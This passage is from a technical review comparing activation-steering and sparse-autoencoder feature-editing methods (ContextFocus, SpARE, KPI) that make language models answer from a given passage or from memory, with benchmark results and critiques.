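ContextFocus adds the vector at every token the model generates, rather than once at the end of the prompt, so the effect of one addition doesn't have to last through a long answer. The formula covers only positions after the last input token, but the edit probably begins slightly earlier, perhaps at the formatting tokens after the user's message. The model predicts the first generated token from the last position of the prompt, so the formula taken literally would leave that token unchanged. In some of the examples, however, steering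 changes the first word. When the passage names Brian Niccol as the CEO of Starbucks, the unedited Llama model says that the CEO is Kevin Johnson, and the steered model answers "Brian Niccol".

All the main experiments use a strength of 2. On 1,000 questions, raising the strength from 0 to 2 increased Llama-3.1-8B's rate of context answers from 36.1% to 70.8%. The rate fell to 57.3% at a strength of 3 and to 24.3% at 4, which is lower than without steering. These drops came from the model's output breaking down, not from a return to memory, since the rate of memory answers fell throughout, to 5.0%. In one example at a strength of 3, the model wrote "mother's" over and over.

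Anand and colleagues measure this breakdown with a *local loop rate*, which counts how often a phrase of one to three tokens repeats immediately. The share of outputs with a rate above 5% was 0.2% at a strength of 2, 4.2% at 3 and 52.9% at 4. This measure misses damaged outputs that contain no repetition, such as the answer "Brian Nic" to the Starbucks question at a strength of 3.

### Results on ConFiQA

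The main test is ConFiQA, a benchmark of counterfactual passages by Bi and colleagues, who also developed ContextDPO. It has three parts with 6,000 questions each:

- QA questions need one fact from the passage.
- MR questions need several steps of reasoning, and the passage alters one of the facts involved.
- MC questions also need several steps, but the passage alters more than one fact.

According to the passage in one multi-step example, Batman originated from France and France's official language is Irish. The question is about the official language of Batman's country of origin, so the context answer is "Irish".

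Anand and colleagues used 1,500 questions from each part to compare ContextFocus with COIECD, a decoding method that contrasts the model's predictions under different contexts, and ContextDPO, which fine-tunes the model to prefer answers that agree with the passage. In every prompt, they told the model to answer according to the context. In half of the tests, they also presented the passage as something Bob had said and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion". The table shows the percentage of outputs with the context answer, not counting those that explicitly rejected it.

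| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, QA | Llama-3.1-8B, MR | Llama-3.1-8B, MC | Mistral-7B, QA | Mistral-7B, MR | Mistral-7B, MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 35.3 | 30.2 | 12.5 | 58.9 | 29.3 | 19.7 |
| COIECD | 35.5 | 34.1 | 14.8 | 62.1 | 32.9 | 25.9 |
| ContextDPO | 58.4 | 57.5 | 46.3 | 72.9 | 42.2 | 32.9 |
| ContextFocus | 70.9 | 54.5 | 53.3 | 67.8 | 40.5 | 35.1 |
| Opinion prompt | 70.4 | 36.9 | 30.0 | 66.3 | 42.0 | 37.1 |
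| Opinion prompt + COIECD | 69.7 | 41.9 | 36.6 | 71.0 | 45.0 | 42.5 |
| Opinion prompt + ContextDPO | 81.1 | 59.8 | 59.1 | 77.4 | 57.3 | 56.9 |
| Opinion prompt + ContextFocus | 77.5 | 48.9 | 48.6 | 75.1 | 51.4 | 50.6 |

Without the opinion prompt, steering did much better than COIECD in all six columns and beat ContextDPO in three. On Llama, rewording the prompt worked as well as steering on the QA questions, but steering did much better on the multi-step questions. On Mistral, steering and rewording the prompt scored within about two points of each other on all three parts.

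Anand and colleagues describe steering and prompting as complementary. On Mistral, combining them beat using either alone. On Llama, the combination helped with QA questions but reduced the rate on MR from 54.5% to 48.9% and on MC from 53.3% to 48.6%. Possibly the prompt already moves the activation towards the passage, and adding a fixed vector then moves it too far. The opinion prompt with ContextDPO had the highest rate in every column.

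On Llama-3.1-70B, steering alone raised the rate of context answers from 47.3% to 65.9% on QA, from 37.1% to 47.3% on MR and from 28.8% to 40.9% on MC. The opinion prompt alone did better on MR (52.1%) and MC (50.6%). Adding steering to that prompt raised the rate by another 10.7 points on QA, but by less than 3 points on MR and on MC. The method still works on a model almost nine times larger, but most of the improvement on the harder MR and MC questions comes from the opinion prompt.

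On MC, steering raised Llama's rate of context answers by about 41 points, but only 17.2% of the unedited model's outputs contained the memory answer. Most of the new context answers must therefore have replaced outputs that matched neither answer, rather than memory answers. Steering also halved the average length of Llama's answers, from 31.2 tokens to 15.6. Without steering, the model often commented on the false claim, for example by writing that France's official language is "actually French, not Irish", which the scoring does not accept.

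Steering can also stop the model from answering from memory when the passage doesn't contain the answer. Given a passage about the first Harry Potter book and a question about the prophecy in the fifth, the unedited model answered from memory, while the steered model replied that the text contained no prophecy. Anand and colleagues count this as a benefit for applications that must stay within a document, but it would be a drawback for someone who wanted to know about the prophecy.

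### What the vector contains

ContextFocus contrasts prompts that differ in both the instruction and the passage. Anand and colleagues also built a vector for each change alone, one from adding the passage and the other from adding the instruction to a prompt that already had the passage. Unedited Llama-3.1-8B answered from the context on 55.5% of NQ-Swap questions. The passage vector raised this to 67.0%, the instruction vector to 64.0% and the combined vector to 75.4%. They conclude that contrasting both captures the behaviour best.

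However, the combined vector is exactly the sum of the other two. With $s$ for the instruction, $c$ for the passage and $q$ for the question,

$$h(s,c,q) - h(q) = \left[h(s,c,q) - h(c,q)\right] + \left[h(c,q) - h(q)\right].$$

If the two parts point in similar directions, their sum is longer than either, so the same steering strength moves the activation further. Some of the advantage may therefore come from a larger step rather than a better direction. Scaling all three vectors to the same length before comparing them would show how much of the advantage comes from step size.

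A vector made from 1,500 ConFiQA training questions was almost identical to one made from 13,500 (cosine similarity 0.9999). The choice of questions may matter more than their number. Llama steered with the ConFiQA vectors answered from the context on about 55% of QA, 44% of MR and 26% of MC questions, all below the rates for the vector from NQ-Swap. This is surprising because the ConFiQA vectors came from the same benchmark as the test questions, and Anand and colleagues do not explain it.

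Lou and colleagues found smaller effects when they ran ContextFocus themselves. On NQ-Swap, it raised the share of answers that Llama-3.1-8B took from the context from 49.4% to 56.8%, compared with an increase of about 20 points in the original work. Across the four models they tested, the gains were 5.4 to 7.4 points on NQ-Swap and 3.3 to 4.2 points on Macnoise. Their stricter scoring and restriction to facts the model knows may explain part of the difference.

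### Steering in both directions

ContextFocus is meant to steer models only toward the context answer. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) try to steer them toward either the context answer or the answer from memory. They used three small models: Gemma2-2B, OLMo-2-1B and T5Gemma-2B, which has a separate encoder for reading the prompt.

One method includes a passage in both sets of prompts and varies its relevance. It uses facts of 27 types, such as the continent where a place lies, and pairs each fact with a false answer. A language model then writes a relevant sentence and an irrelevant one, each 12 to 16 words long. For Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, the relevant sentence places it in the Americas, while the irrelevant one mentions the Americas as a source of heirloom seeds. The vector is the average activation for irrelevant sentences minus the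 average for relevant ones.

Unlike ContextFocus, this keeps the length of the passage and the false answer the same in both sets, so the vector should mostly reflect whether the sentence addresses the question. Adding the vector makes a relevant claim look more like an unrelated remark, which should make the model more likely to answer from memory. Subtracting it should make an unrelated remark look relevant.

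Farahani and colleagues add the vector at the false answer in the passage, at the subject of the question (such as "Elkhorn Ridge"), or at the last token. They take their test questions from PopQA and EntityQuestions, two datasets about named entities, and keep only those for which the model can produce the true answer from memory and the false one from a passage that states it.

The recall test uses a passage that states the false answer outright, for example that a person "was born in" the wrong city. The edit succeeds if the model gives the true answer. The copying test uses a passage that only mentions the false answer, as in "Official logs include the Turkey entry." The edit succeeds if the model answers "Turkey" anyway.

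Farahani and colleagues tried strengths of 1, 3, 30 and 100 and judged −3 best for copying and +30 best for recall. Copying worked from any of the three positions and hardly affected perplexity, a measure of how improbable the output text is. Recall worked only when they steered at the false answer in the passage, and it sharply raised perplexity. They therefore conclude that copying is easier to induce.

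The best success rates show the opposite pattern. The table gives the highest percentage of exactly correct outputs at any layer on PopQA when the edit is made at the false answer.

| Goal and order of the prompt | Gemma2-2B | T5Gemma-2B | OLMo-2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, question first | 66 | 74 | 25 |
| Copying, question first | 34 | 46 | 15 |
| Recall, passage first | 54 | 70 | 52 |
| Copying, passage first | 3 | 21 | 8 |

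Recall reached a higher peak success rate than copying in every case, and did so on EntityQuestions too. Copying is easier only in that it takes less strength, works from more positions and does less damage to the text. When the passage came first, the edit almost never made Gemma copy.

### Is copying really easier?

Farahani and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to what each answer requires. For a context answer, the edit only has to direct the model's attention to text already in the prompt, which they call reactivation. For a memory answer, the model must stop using the false claim and retrieve the true fact from its weights.

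Measurements of attention in Gemma support this account. After the false answer was edited to induce recall, attention to it jumped at that layer and then collapsed, while attention to the subject rose. The output then switched to the true answer. Editing the subject or the last token also reduced copying, but the model did not give the true answer instead. Stopping the model from copying is therefore not enough to make it recall.

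Still, their experiment doesn't establish that copying is easier in general. The system prompt told the models to copy the answer from the context if it was there and to use internal knowledge only if it was absent or unclear. When the passage clearly stated a false answer, steering towards memory had to overcome that instruction. Farahani and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction may have shaped their results. The low success rates in the copying test are also weak evidence about normal conflicts, because "Turkey" is not an answer the passage supports.

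The tenfold difference in strength is also hard to interpret. The experiments included no strengths between 3 and 30, so the smallest strength that works for recall could be much lower than 30. In Gemma, the edit worked best at layer 6 for recall and layer 12 for copying. Each layer has its own vector, and these vectors can differ in length, so a multiplier of 30 at one layer may not move the activations ten times as far as a multiplier of 3 at another.

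Lou and colleagues compare the two directions more fairly because they use the same conflicting passages for both. They average the activations for questions alone and subtract the average for questions with conflicting passages. The resulting vector is close to ContextFocus's passage vector with the sign reversed. They choose the layer where the two averages have the lowest cosine similarity and edit only the last token of the prompt. The table shows how many percentage points each edit added to the rate of the requested answer.

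| Model | NQ-Swap, towards memory | NQ-Swap, towards context | Macnoise, towards memory | Macnoise, towards context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.1 | 6.1 | 11.4 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.1 | 19.3 | 3.7 | 12.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 48.1 | 12.8 | 31.4 | 15.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 16.8 | 14.4 | 11.3 | 7.3 |

On three of the four models, steering towards memory gained more than steering towards context. The same was true on Llama for the SAE edits that Lou and colleagues re-ran. Starting rates explain only part of this difference. A rate that is already high has less room to rise, but on Macnoise the unedited Gemma model gave far fewer context answers than memory answers, and steering towards memory still gained about twice as much as steering towards context.

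Editing the last token raised Gemma-2-9B's rate of memory answers on NQ-Swap from 32.8% to 80.9%, which contradicts the idea that the last token is too late for recall. Steering toward memory also didn't consistently need much more strength than steering toward context. For Llama, the selected strengths were +1.6 for memory and −1.4 for context on two datasets, +2.8 and −2.0 on a third, and +3.0 and −1.0 on a fourth. The asymmetry that Farahani and colleagues found may be limited to very small models, to their vector or to their prompts.

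In *Task Matters* (2025), unsteered models were still influenced by the passage when told to use only their own knowledge, and by memory when told to use only the passage. How well a model knows a fact may matter more than whether it is steered towards context or memory. *That's Deprecated!* reports that the success of steering depends on both the task and the intended source. It suggests that information a model saw often in training forms robust representations, which make the model easier to steer towards memory.

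### Suppressed or unknown?

When a model does not answer from memory, it may have favoured the passage or never learned the fact. When Lou and colleagues build their vector, they extend the closed-book test to four paraphrases of each question, which makes a lucky guess less likely. Farahani and colleagues also filter for facts the model can produce, so a lack of knowledge does not explain why recall was harder in their experiment.

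Even when a fact is known in this sense, adding a passage can change the model's answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites tests on six models in which a passage displaced the trained answer in over 60% of cases, whether or not the passage was relevant. In one of Lou and colleagues' failure cases, the passage places George V Coast in Africa instead of Antarctica, and the model answered "Africa" at every strength up to +3.0. The model had passed the closed-book test on this question, so the knowledge was present, but the edit failed to bring it out.

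Another check is to vary only the conflicting evidence. When Lou and colleagues increased its strength from 1 to 8 on their scale, the Llama model's rate of memory answers on NQ-Swap fell from 33.7% to 17.1% without steering and from 56.8% to 47.9% with it. The model's weights did not change, so the extra evidence must have caused the fall. This supports the part of Farahani and colleagues' explanation in which recall has to overcome competing text.

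Researchers can also look for the answer inside the model. The *logit lens* converts the residual stream at each layer into token probabilities, much like the Patchscope that Minder and colleagues used. *CoRect* (2026) applies it to a question about the number of episodes in a television season. The correct answer, 111, ranks high in the middle layers, but the model outputs 5. *CoRect* reports 154 cases where the correct answer appears in the middle layers and then fades, and 128 where it ranks first until the last layer. If an answer absent from the prompt showed this pattern, the model would clearly have retrieved it from memory. Finding no trace of the answer would be weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because the passage might have prevented retrieval from starting.

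"Suppression" may also be a misleading word for what happens to the memory answer. Zhang and Lin (2026), in *Simulated Adoption*, find that conflicting text adds a vector at nearly a right angle to the signal for the true answer, which rotates the activation towards another output without shrinking that signal. For example, if the first coordinate represents the true answer and the second the false one, an activation of (3, 0) might become (3, 5). The true answer's signal is still 3, but the false answer's is now larger. On this account, steering towards memory could work by removing the 5, without strengthening the memory signal.

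A third possibility is that the edit itself damages recall. Applying the same vector with no conflicting passage in the prompt tests this, and Lou and colleagues did so on questions that the unedited model always answered correctly. The vector meant to favour memory reduced accuracy to 98.0% on ParaConflict, a set of synthetic conflicts, and to 80.8% on Macnoise. Steering may therefore fail to recover some memory answers on Macnoise because the vector damages recall, and a closed-book test on the unedited model would not reveal this.

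## Editing sparse-autoencoder features at inference time

An averaged steering vector makes the same change to every prompt, and it includes whatever else differed between the two sets of examples. Zhao and colleagues designed SpARE to avoid both problems. It uses an SAE to find features whose activity correlates with the choice between context and memory, then calculates how much of each feature to remove or add for each prompt. In their tests, it steered short answers toward either source better than dense vectors, decoding methods and demonstrations did. The features may not be specific to the choice of source, because removing them stops the model from giving either answer.

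### Choosing the features

The first step is to run the model on prompts with a conflicting passage and sort them by whether the model answers from the passage or from memory. Both groups contain conflicting passages, so the presence of a passage can't explain the differences between them, although it can for the ContextFocus vector. But the groups contain different questions. If a model tends to answer from memory when a fact is famous, a feature that is active for famous people will also separate the groups.

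The SAE then encodes the residual stream at the last token of each prompt. For each feature, Zhao and colleagues calculate the *mutual information* between its activity $Z_i$ and the answer $Y$, which is either the context answer $C$ or the memory answer $M$:

$$I(Z_i;Y)=\sum_{z}\sum_{y\in\{C,M\}}P(z,y)\log\frac{P(z,y)}{P(z)P(y)}.$$

Mutual information measures how much a feature's activity reveals about whether an answer comes from the context or from memory. Suppose half of the answers come from the context, and a feature is active before 80% of the context answers and 20% of the memory answers. Knowing whether the feature is active removes about 0.28 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer's source. A feature that is active before half of each kind of answer removes none.

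Within each layer, SpARE takes features from the top of the ranking until they account for a fixed share of the total mutual information. The share was 7% for Llama-3-8B, 6% for Llama-2-7B and 1% for Gemma-2-9B. For Gemma, this gave about 400 features across six layers, with 55 to 107 in each. These features are a tiny part of the dictionary. Because almost all SAE features are zero on any given prompt, it would be better to compare their number with the number of features active at once.

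Mutual information does not show which answer a feature favours, since a feature with the two percentages reversed would get the same score. SpARE therefore compares each feature's average activity in the two groups. Features with a higher average before context answers go into the context set, and the rest go into the memory set. About 240 of the Gemma features went into the context set and 160 into the memory set.

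This produces two lists of target values. The list $z_C$ contains the average activity of each context feature before context answers, and zeros for all other features. The list $z_M$ does the same for memory features before memory answers. Zhao and colleagues found that good control required at least 128 examples.

SpARE selects features by correlation, so it has the same weakness as a linear probe. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats an SAE as a set of linear probes with unknown labels, in which the encoder detects a concept and the decoder generates it. SpARE ranks features by the encoder's output but edits with the decoder's directions, so a feature that predicts well whether the model will use context or memory may still have little effect when added.

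### Calculating the edit

To steer towards memory, SpARE removes context features and adds memory features. For a prompt with feature activity $z$, the amounts are

$$z^- = \min(z, z_C), \qquad z^+ = \max(z_M - z, 0),$$

worked out separately for each feature. The decoder turns both lists back into vectors, and the edit adds their difference to the original activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha\sum_i \left(z_i^+ - z_i^-\right) f_i.$$

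To steer towards context, $z_C$ and $z_M$ swap places.

For example, a context feature and a memory feature might have activity $z = (4, 0.5)$ on some prompt, with targets $z_C = (3, 0)$ and $z_M = (0, 2)$. The edit subtracts $\min(4, 3) = 3$ from the context feature's activity and adds $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$ to the memory feature's, bringing it up to its target. The table shows the same calculation for two more prompts. The last two columns give the intended activity after the edit, ignoring the overlap between features.

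| Activity $z$ | Removed from first | Added to second | Result with $\alpha = 1$ | Result with $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0.5) | 3 | 1.5 | (1, 2) | (−2, 3.5) |
| (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1.5 | (0, 2) | (−1, 3.5) |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 0 | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |

A fixed vector would subtract 3 from the first feature and add 2 to the second for every prompt. It would change the third prompt's values to (−3, 5), while SpARE leaves them unchanged because that prompt has no context feature to remove and already has plenty of the memory feature.

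With $\alpha = 1$, the edit never subtracts more of a feature than the prompt had and never raises one above its target. But Zhao and colleagues used larger strengths throughout: 2 for Llama-3-8B, 2.2 for Llama-2-7B, and, for Gemma-2-9B, 3 when steering towards context and 1.8 when steering towards memory. In the first row of the table, a strength of 2 subtracts 6 from a feature whose activity was only 4. An SAE never assigns a negative activity to a feature, so the edited activation may be unlike anything ordinary text produces. At these strengths, the only remaining limits are that SpARE does not subtract from absent features or add to features already at their target.

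SpARE edits only the last token of the prompt, in several layers: the 13th to 16th in Llama-3-8B, the 12th to 15th in Llama-2-7B, and the 23rd to 25th and 29th to 31st in Gemma-2-9B. When Zhao and colleagues edited one layer at a time in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, editing the middle layers had the largest effect.

### What the SAE leaves out

It might seem simpler to change the feature values and let the SAE decode the whole list into a new activation. Zhao and colleagues tried this, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. They attribute the failure to the SAE's reconstruction error. The original activation is the sum of the SAE's reconstruction and an error $e$:

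$$h = \hat{h} + e.$$

Decoding the edited list gives $\hat{h}$ plus the intended changes but loses $e$. SpARE keeps $e$ by adding the changes directly to $h$. This also allows strengths above 1, which editing the list would not, because values in the list cannot be negative.

The loss of $e$ would occur even if the edit changed no features, so this failure is mainly evidence about the SAE. The part of the activation that the SAE misses evidently contains information the model needs to answer. Some of that information may concern the choice between context and memory. If so, SpARE cannot find or edit that information, however well it selects features.

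### Results on NQ-Swap

All the tests on NQ-Swap measure exact matches with the requested answer. Every prompt includes three demonstrations. For all methods except one, the demonstrations use unaltered passages, so they don't indicate which source to prefer. The remaining method steers the model through the demonstrations, which pair altered passages with either the context answer or the memory answer.

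Three of the other methods edit activations. ActAdd adds the difference between average activations, as in the previous section. TaskVec replaces the residual stream at one layer with an average from runs that ended in the requested kind of answer. SEA computes its edit from positive, negative and neutral examples, and the table reports its non-linear version. The remaining two adjust output probabilities. DoLa contrasts predictions from later and earlier layers, while context-aware decoding contrasts predictions with and without the passage. The table gives the percentage of exact matches when each method steers towards each answer.

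| Method | Llama-3-8B, memory | Llama-3-8B, context | Llama-2-7B, memory | Llama-2-7B, context | Gemma-2-9B, memory | Gemma-2-9B, context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 26.6 | 42.7 | 22.2 | 41.7 | 26.3 | 46.0 |
| TaskVec | 24.2 | 41.9 | 24.9 | 38.3 | 29.9 | 45.5 |
| ActAdd | 37.9 | 51.9 | 31.4 | 47.5 | 27.7 | 46.9 |
| SEA | 13.6 | 57.1 | 16.7 | 48.0 | 23.8 | 61.5 |
| DoLa | 25.5 | 44.3 | 16.5 | 33.5 | 20.6 | 15.9 |
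| Context-aware decoding | 33.7 | 65.7 | 31.2 | 54.7 | 41.2 | 63.1 |
| Demonstrations | 43.7 | 73.4 | 31.7 | 63.3 | 43.1 | 70.2 |
| SpARE | 47.5 | 77.7 | 43.8 | 69.3 | 44.1 | 73.8 |

SpARE has the highest rate in every column. On Llama-3-8B, it raised memory answers by about 21 points and context answers by 35. It also made the results more stable across five sets of demonstrations. The deviation in Llama-3-8B's rate of context answers fell from 8.4 points without an edit to 1.2 with SpARE.

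However, SpARE often beats demonstrations by only a small margin. On Gemma, it produced about one point more memory answers, with deviations of 1.3 points for SpARE and 3.6 for the demonstrations, so the two are effectively tied. The comparison also used only three demonstrations, and more might have done better.

The comparison with ActAdd does not isolate the benefit of using SAE features. SpARE edits four to six layers at a tuned strength, while Zhao and colleagues chose the best layer for ActAdd but describe no search over its strength. ActAdd's low scores could therefore reflect a weaker edit rather than the drawbacks of dense vectors.

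Lou and colleagues compared SpARE with their tuned dense vector, described in the previous section. Across four models, two datasets and both directions, the dense vector beat SpARE in 12 of 16 cases. SpARE won towards memory on Llama-3.1-8B and towards context on Gemma-2-9B, on both datasets. No gap was larger than 5.4 points. A small lead for their own method is weak evidence that it is better, but SpARE showed no general advantage over a dense vector in this comparison.

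### Results on Macnoise

The language-model rewrites in Macnoise give a different ranking of the methods.

| Method | Llama-3-8B, memory | Llama-3-8B, context | Llama-2-7B, memory | Llama-2-7B, context | Gemma-2-9B, memory | Gemma-2-9B, context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 19.0 | 69.4 | 22.4 | 62.4 | 17.1 | 59.3 |
| TaskVec | 21.2 | 88.5 | 22.9 | 86.9 | 28.9 | 59.3 |
| Context-aware decoding | 28.6 | 78.7 | 30.8 | 70.1 | 33.2 | 64.1 |
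| Demonstrations | 29.5 | 51.8 | 31.2 | 47.5 | 21.9 | 47.2 |
| SpARE | 30.7 | 92.2 | 35.4 | 87.3 | 35.5 | 88.0 |

TaskVec, which did not usefully steer models towards context on NQ-Swap, comes within four points of SpARE on Llama-3-8B and within half a point on Llama-2-7B. This is striking because TaskVec overwrites the entire activation at the last token with the same average on every prompt, which removes anything specific to the question at that position in that layer. Later layers can still read the question and the passage from other positions. On these two models, putting the last token into a general state of answering from the passage was apparently enough, without singling out particular features. On Gemma, TaskVec had no effect towards context, while SpARE gained almost 29 points.

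Strangely, demonstrations that showed the model following altered passages reduced context answers by 12 to 18 points compared with no edit. SpARE's lead of about 40 points over demonstrations is less impressive than it looks, since the unedited model also beat them. At NAACL 2025, Zhao and colleagues summarised SpARE's advantage as 10% over earlier activation-editing methods and 15% over contrastive decoding, but these averages hide large differences between models and datasets.

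### Changing some answers and preserving others

An overall rate does not show which answers an edit changed, so Zhao and colleagues grouped the NQ-Swap questions by the unedited model's answer and ran two further tests. The first steers the model against its original choice, for example towards memory on questions where it gave the context answer. SpARE switched more answers than the decoding methods and the other activation edits with both directions combined. Switching answers towards memory was harder than switching them towards context for every method.

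Zhang, Sun and colleagues repeated the switch towards context in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026), using questions where the unedited model gave its memory answer despite an altered passage. Another language model judged the outputs. The table shows the percentage of outputs that changed to the context answer.

| Method | Llama-3-8B, NQ-Swap | Llama-3.1-8B, NQ-Swap | Gemma-2-9B, NQ-Swap | Llama-3-8B, Macnoise | Llama-3.1-8B, Macnoise | Gemma-2-9B, Macnoise |
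|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 22.8 | 16.0 | 13.7 | 9.8 | 15.5 | 7.5 |
| Context-aware decoding | 8.2 | 14.7 | 11.5 | 16.8 | 14.8 | 17.0 |
| SpARE | 68.8 | 48.8 | 69.5 | 55.7 | 54.3 | 43.0 |

On the questions where the model resists the passage, SpARE succeeds at least two and a half times as often as either alternative. Another group obtained this result, which is probably the best evidence in SpARE's favour.

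The 48.8% switching rate is hard to reconcile with the much smaller effect that Lou and colleagues measured. Without editing, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered from memory on a third of their NQ-Swap questions. Switching 48.8% of those answers would have raised the rate of context answers by about 16 points, but SpARE raised it by only 3.3. They used the instruct model and a different scoring rule, which may explain part of the gap.

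In their second test, Zhao and colleagues steer the model towards the answer it already gave, so an ideal edit would change nothing. SpARE preserved about as many answers as demonstrations did, and more than the other activation edits. Context-aware decoding preserved the most context answers but lost many memory answers. Zhao and colleagues conclude that SAE features allow more precise editing than dense activations.

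Questions on which the passage and the model's memory support the same answer are a harder test of precision, because changing which source the model uses should not change its answer. Zhang and colleagues steered three models towards context on such questions, almost all of which the unedited models answered correctly. With SpARE, accuracy fell to between 77% and 88% in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, and to 95% in the other. Accuracy was lowest for Gemma-2-9B on NQ-Swap, where it dropped from 100% to 76.8%. These errors cannot come from choosing the wrong source, so the edit must have disturbed something else.

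Zhang and colleagues also tested SpARE on FaithEval, a benchmark with passages written to support false answers, reusing the features and strengths they had chosen for NQ-Swap and Macnoise. The edit was intended to make the models follow the passage, but with the NQ-Swap settings, the share of answers that did so fell from 51.7% to 22.4% for Llama-3-8B and from 48.0% to 13.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma's share hardly changed with the NQ-Swap settings and rose by about eight percentage points with the Macnoise settings.

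### Removing without adding, and adding without removing

Zhao and colleagues tested three reduced versions of SpARE on NQ-Swap:

- With removal alone, exact matches fell to zero for both the memory answer and the context answer.
- With addition alone, the model did worse than with no edit.
- With an input-independent edit, which removes all of $z_C$ and adds all of $z_M$ whatever the prompt, the results were close to those without an edit.

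They interpret the zero as a sign that SpARE effectively removes the features behind the original behaviour. That is possible, but a badly damaged model would also score zero. If the context features only made the model prefer the passage, removing them should lead it to answer from memory, or at worst leave its answer unchanged, but it gave neither answer. At least some of these features, or the directions that SpARE subtracts for them, must therefore affect something that both kinds of answer need, such as starting a short answer in the demonstrations' format.

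Removing many features together can do damage that removing each one separately does not. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) report that suppressing three features together reduced the model's output on unrelated tasks to placeholder text, while suppressing any one of them at the same strength left those tasks intact. SpARE removes features from a much larger set, and at strengths that push some of them below zero. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also compare their edits with random directions of matched size. The same comparison for SpARE would show whether the zero depends on the particular features removed or any removal of that size would have the same effect.

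Because addition alone worked poorly, Zhao and colleagues stressed the importance of removing unwanted features, but this may hold only for the features they selected. In preliminary tests, Zhang and colleagues found removal less effective and harder to control, and they later outperformed SpARE by adding a much smaller set of features. In SpARE, removal may take away something the model needs to answer, and addition may then put back a version of it that leads the model to use the other source.

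The most surprising result is that the input-independent version barely affected the answers, even though for each feature it removes at least as much as SpARE does and adds at least as much. The size of the change therefore can't explain SpARE's success, which seems to depend on removing only features that are present on the prompt. This doesn't fit easily with the previous section, where fixed dense vectors did steer the same kinds of model. Zhao and colleagues do not describe retuning the strength for the reduced versions, so a fixed set of SAE features might still work at a different strength.

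In Llama-3-8B, using the full edit at the 15th layer to steer towards context made the residual stream more uneven from the 19th layer onwards, with more of its size in a few extreme coordinates, while steering towards memory made it less uneven. Unedited runs show the same difference between context answers and memory answers, so in this respect the edited runs resemble natural ones. But the pattern appears several layers after the edit, and any method that gets the model to copy from the passage might produce it.

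SpARE finds sets of features that often switch the answer when exchanged for each other in the right amounts. The evidence doesn't show that these features are specific to the choice between context and memory, and both the removal test and the questions without a conflict suggest that many are not.

### Why steering towards memory still often fails

Even with SpARE, none of the three models gave the memory answer to more than 47.5% of NQ-Swap questions or 35.5% of Macnoise questions. Many of the misses may not be failures of steering, because the test sets can include questions that the models could not answer from memory.

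The results for context-aware decoding offer a clue about how many there are. It scores each possible next token $y$ by

$$(1+\beta)\log P(y \mid c, q) - \beta\log P(y \mid q),$$

where $c$ is the passage and $q$ the question. At $\beta = -1$ the first term disappears, and the model answers as if the passage were not there. Zhao and colleagues used $\beta = -0.8$ to steer Llama-3-8B towards memory, which puts four fifths of the weight on the predictions without the passage. The model still gave the memory answer to only 33.7% of NQ-Swap questions. The remaining fifth could account for some of the shortfall, but probably many of the answers were simply not available from memory. Accuracy without the passage on the same questions would settle this, and it would also be a natural baseline, since someone who wants a memory answer can often just delete the passage.

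Lou and colleagues tested SpARE only on facts that each model knew. It produced the memory answer to 77.3% of NQ-Swap questions on Gemma-2-9B, 58.7% on Llama-3.1-8B, 55.4% on Mistral-7B and 49.2% on Qwen3-8B. They used instruct models and a different scoring rule, so the restriction to known facts does not fully explain the increase over the original results. On three of the four models, SpARE still failed on more than 40% of questions that the model could answer without a passage.

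## Steering with fewer features

SpARE edits dozens of features in each layer. Zhang and colleagues argue that most of them contribute little and that some interfere. They propose Key Path Identification (KPI), which adds only eight to fifteen features in total. In their tests, KPI switched more answers from memory to context than SpARE did, and it did less damage when memory and context agreed. These results suggest that a small set of features can be enough, but not that KPI finds the right ones for the reason Zhang and colleagues give.

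### Redundant features

SpARE ranks features by mutual information, which scores each feature separately. Suppose feature A makes the model answer from the passage, and the earlier features that activate A also activate feature B, which has no effect on the answer. If A and B are equally active on every prompt, they get the same score, and SpARE selects both. Zhang and colleagues call features like B redundant. They add that when an effective feature ranks low, SpARE can only include it by also including all the less effective features ranked above it.

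The main evidence comes from layers 30 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. On 200 development questions, they steered with each context feature alone and counted how many memory answers changed. Most features changed few answers, but some changed more answers than SpARE did with its whole set of features for that layer. In layer 30, the most effective feature ranked below several weak ones.

The comparison doesn't hold the size of the edit constant. Zhang and colleagues raised each single feature to twice its largest recorded activation, while SpARE's targets are average activations, so some single features may have outperformed SpARE because their edits were larger. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing methods at strengths that shift the model's output probabilities equally.

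Selection scores also predicted steering effects poorly in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026). The coefficient used to select features was typically 130 to 400 times as large as the measured steering effect, and it had the opposite sign in 21% to 50% of cases.

Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested SpARE and three other ranking methods on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B. As they increased the number of features from 100 to 1,500, success generally rose quickly and then levelled off or fell. They also built 32 sets of 100 features, each combining the top 50 with 50 drawn at random from those ranked about 50th to 150th. Some of these sets beat the original top 100. A few of the 32 might do so by luck, so the average result matters more than the best one.

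### How Key Path Identification works

KPI starts from SpARE's ranking and then tests how the features affect one another:

1. In each of a range of layers, take the ten highest-ranked features that are more active before context answers. On Gemma-2-9B, layers 18 to 36 provide 190 candidates.
2. Steer with each candidate alone on ten questions. In its own layer and every later layer in the range, record the five features whose average activity rises most.
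3. Build a directed graph by drawing an arrow, or edge, from the steered candidate to each recorded feature that is also a candidate.
4. Rank all the candidates by their number of incoming edges.
5. Steer with each of the top-ranked candidates alone on 200 questions. The layer that contains the most effective one is the *key layer*.
6. Edit the top-ranked features in the key layer and the layers before it, all at once.

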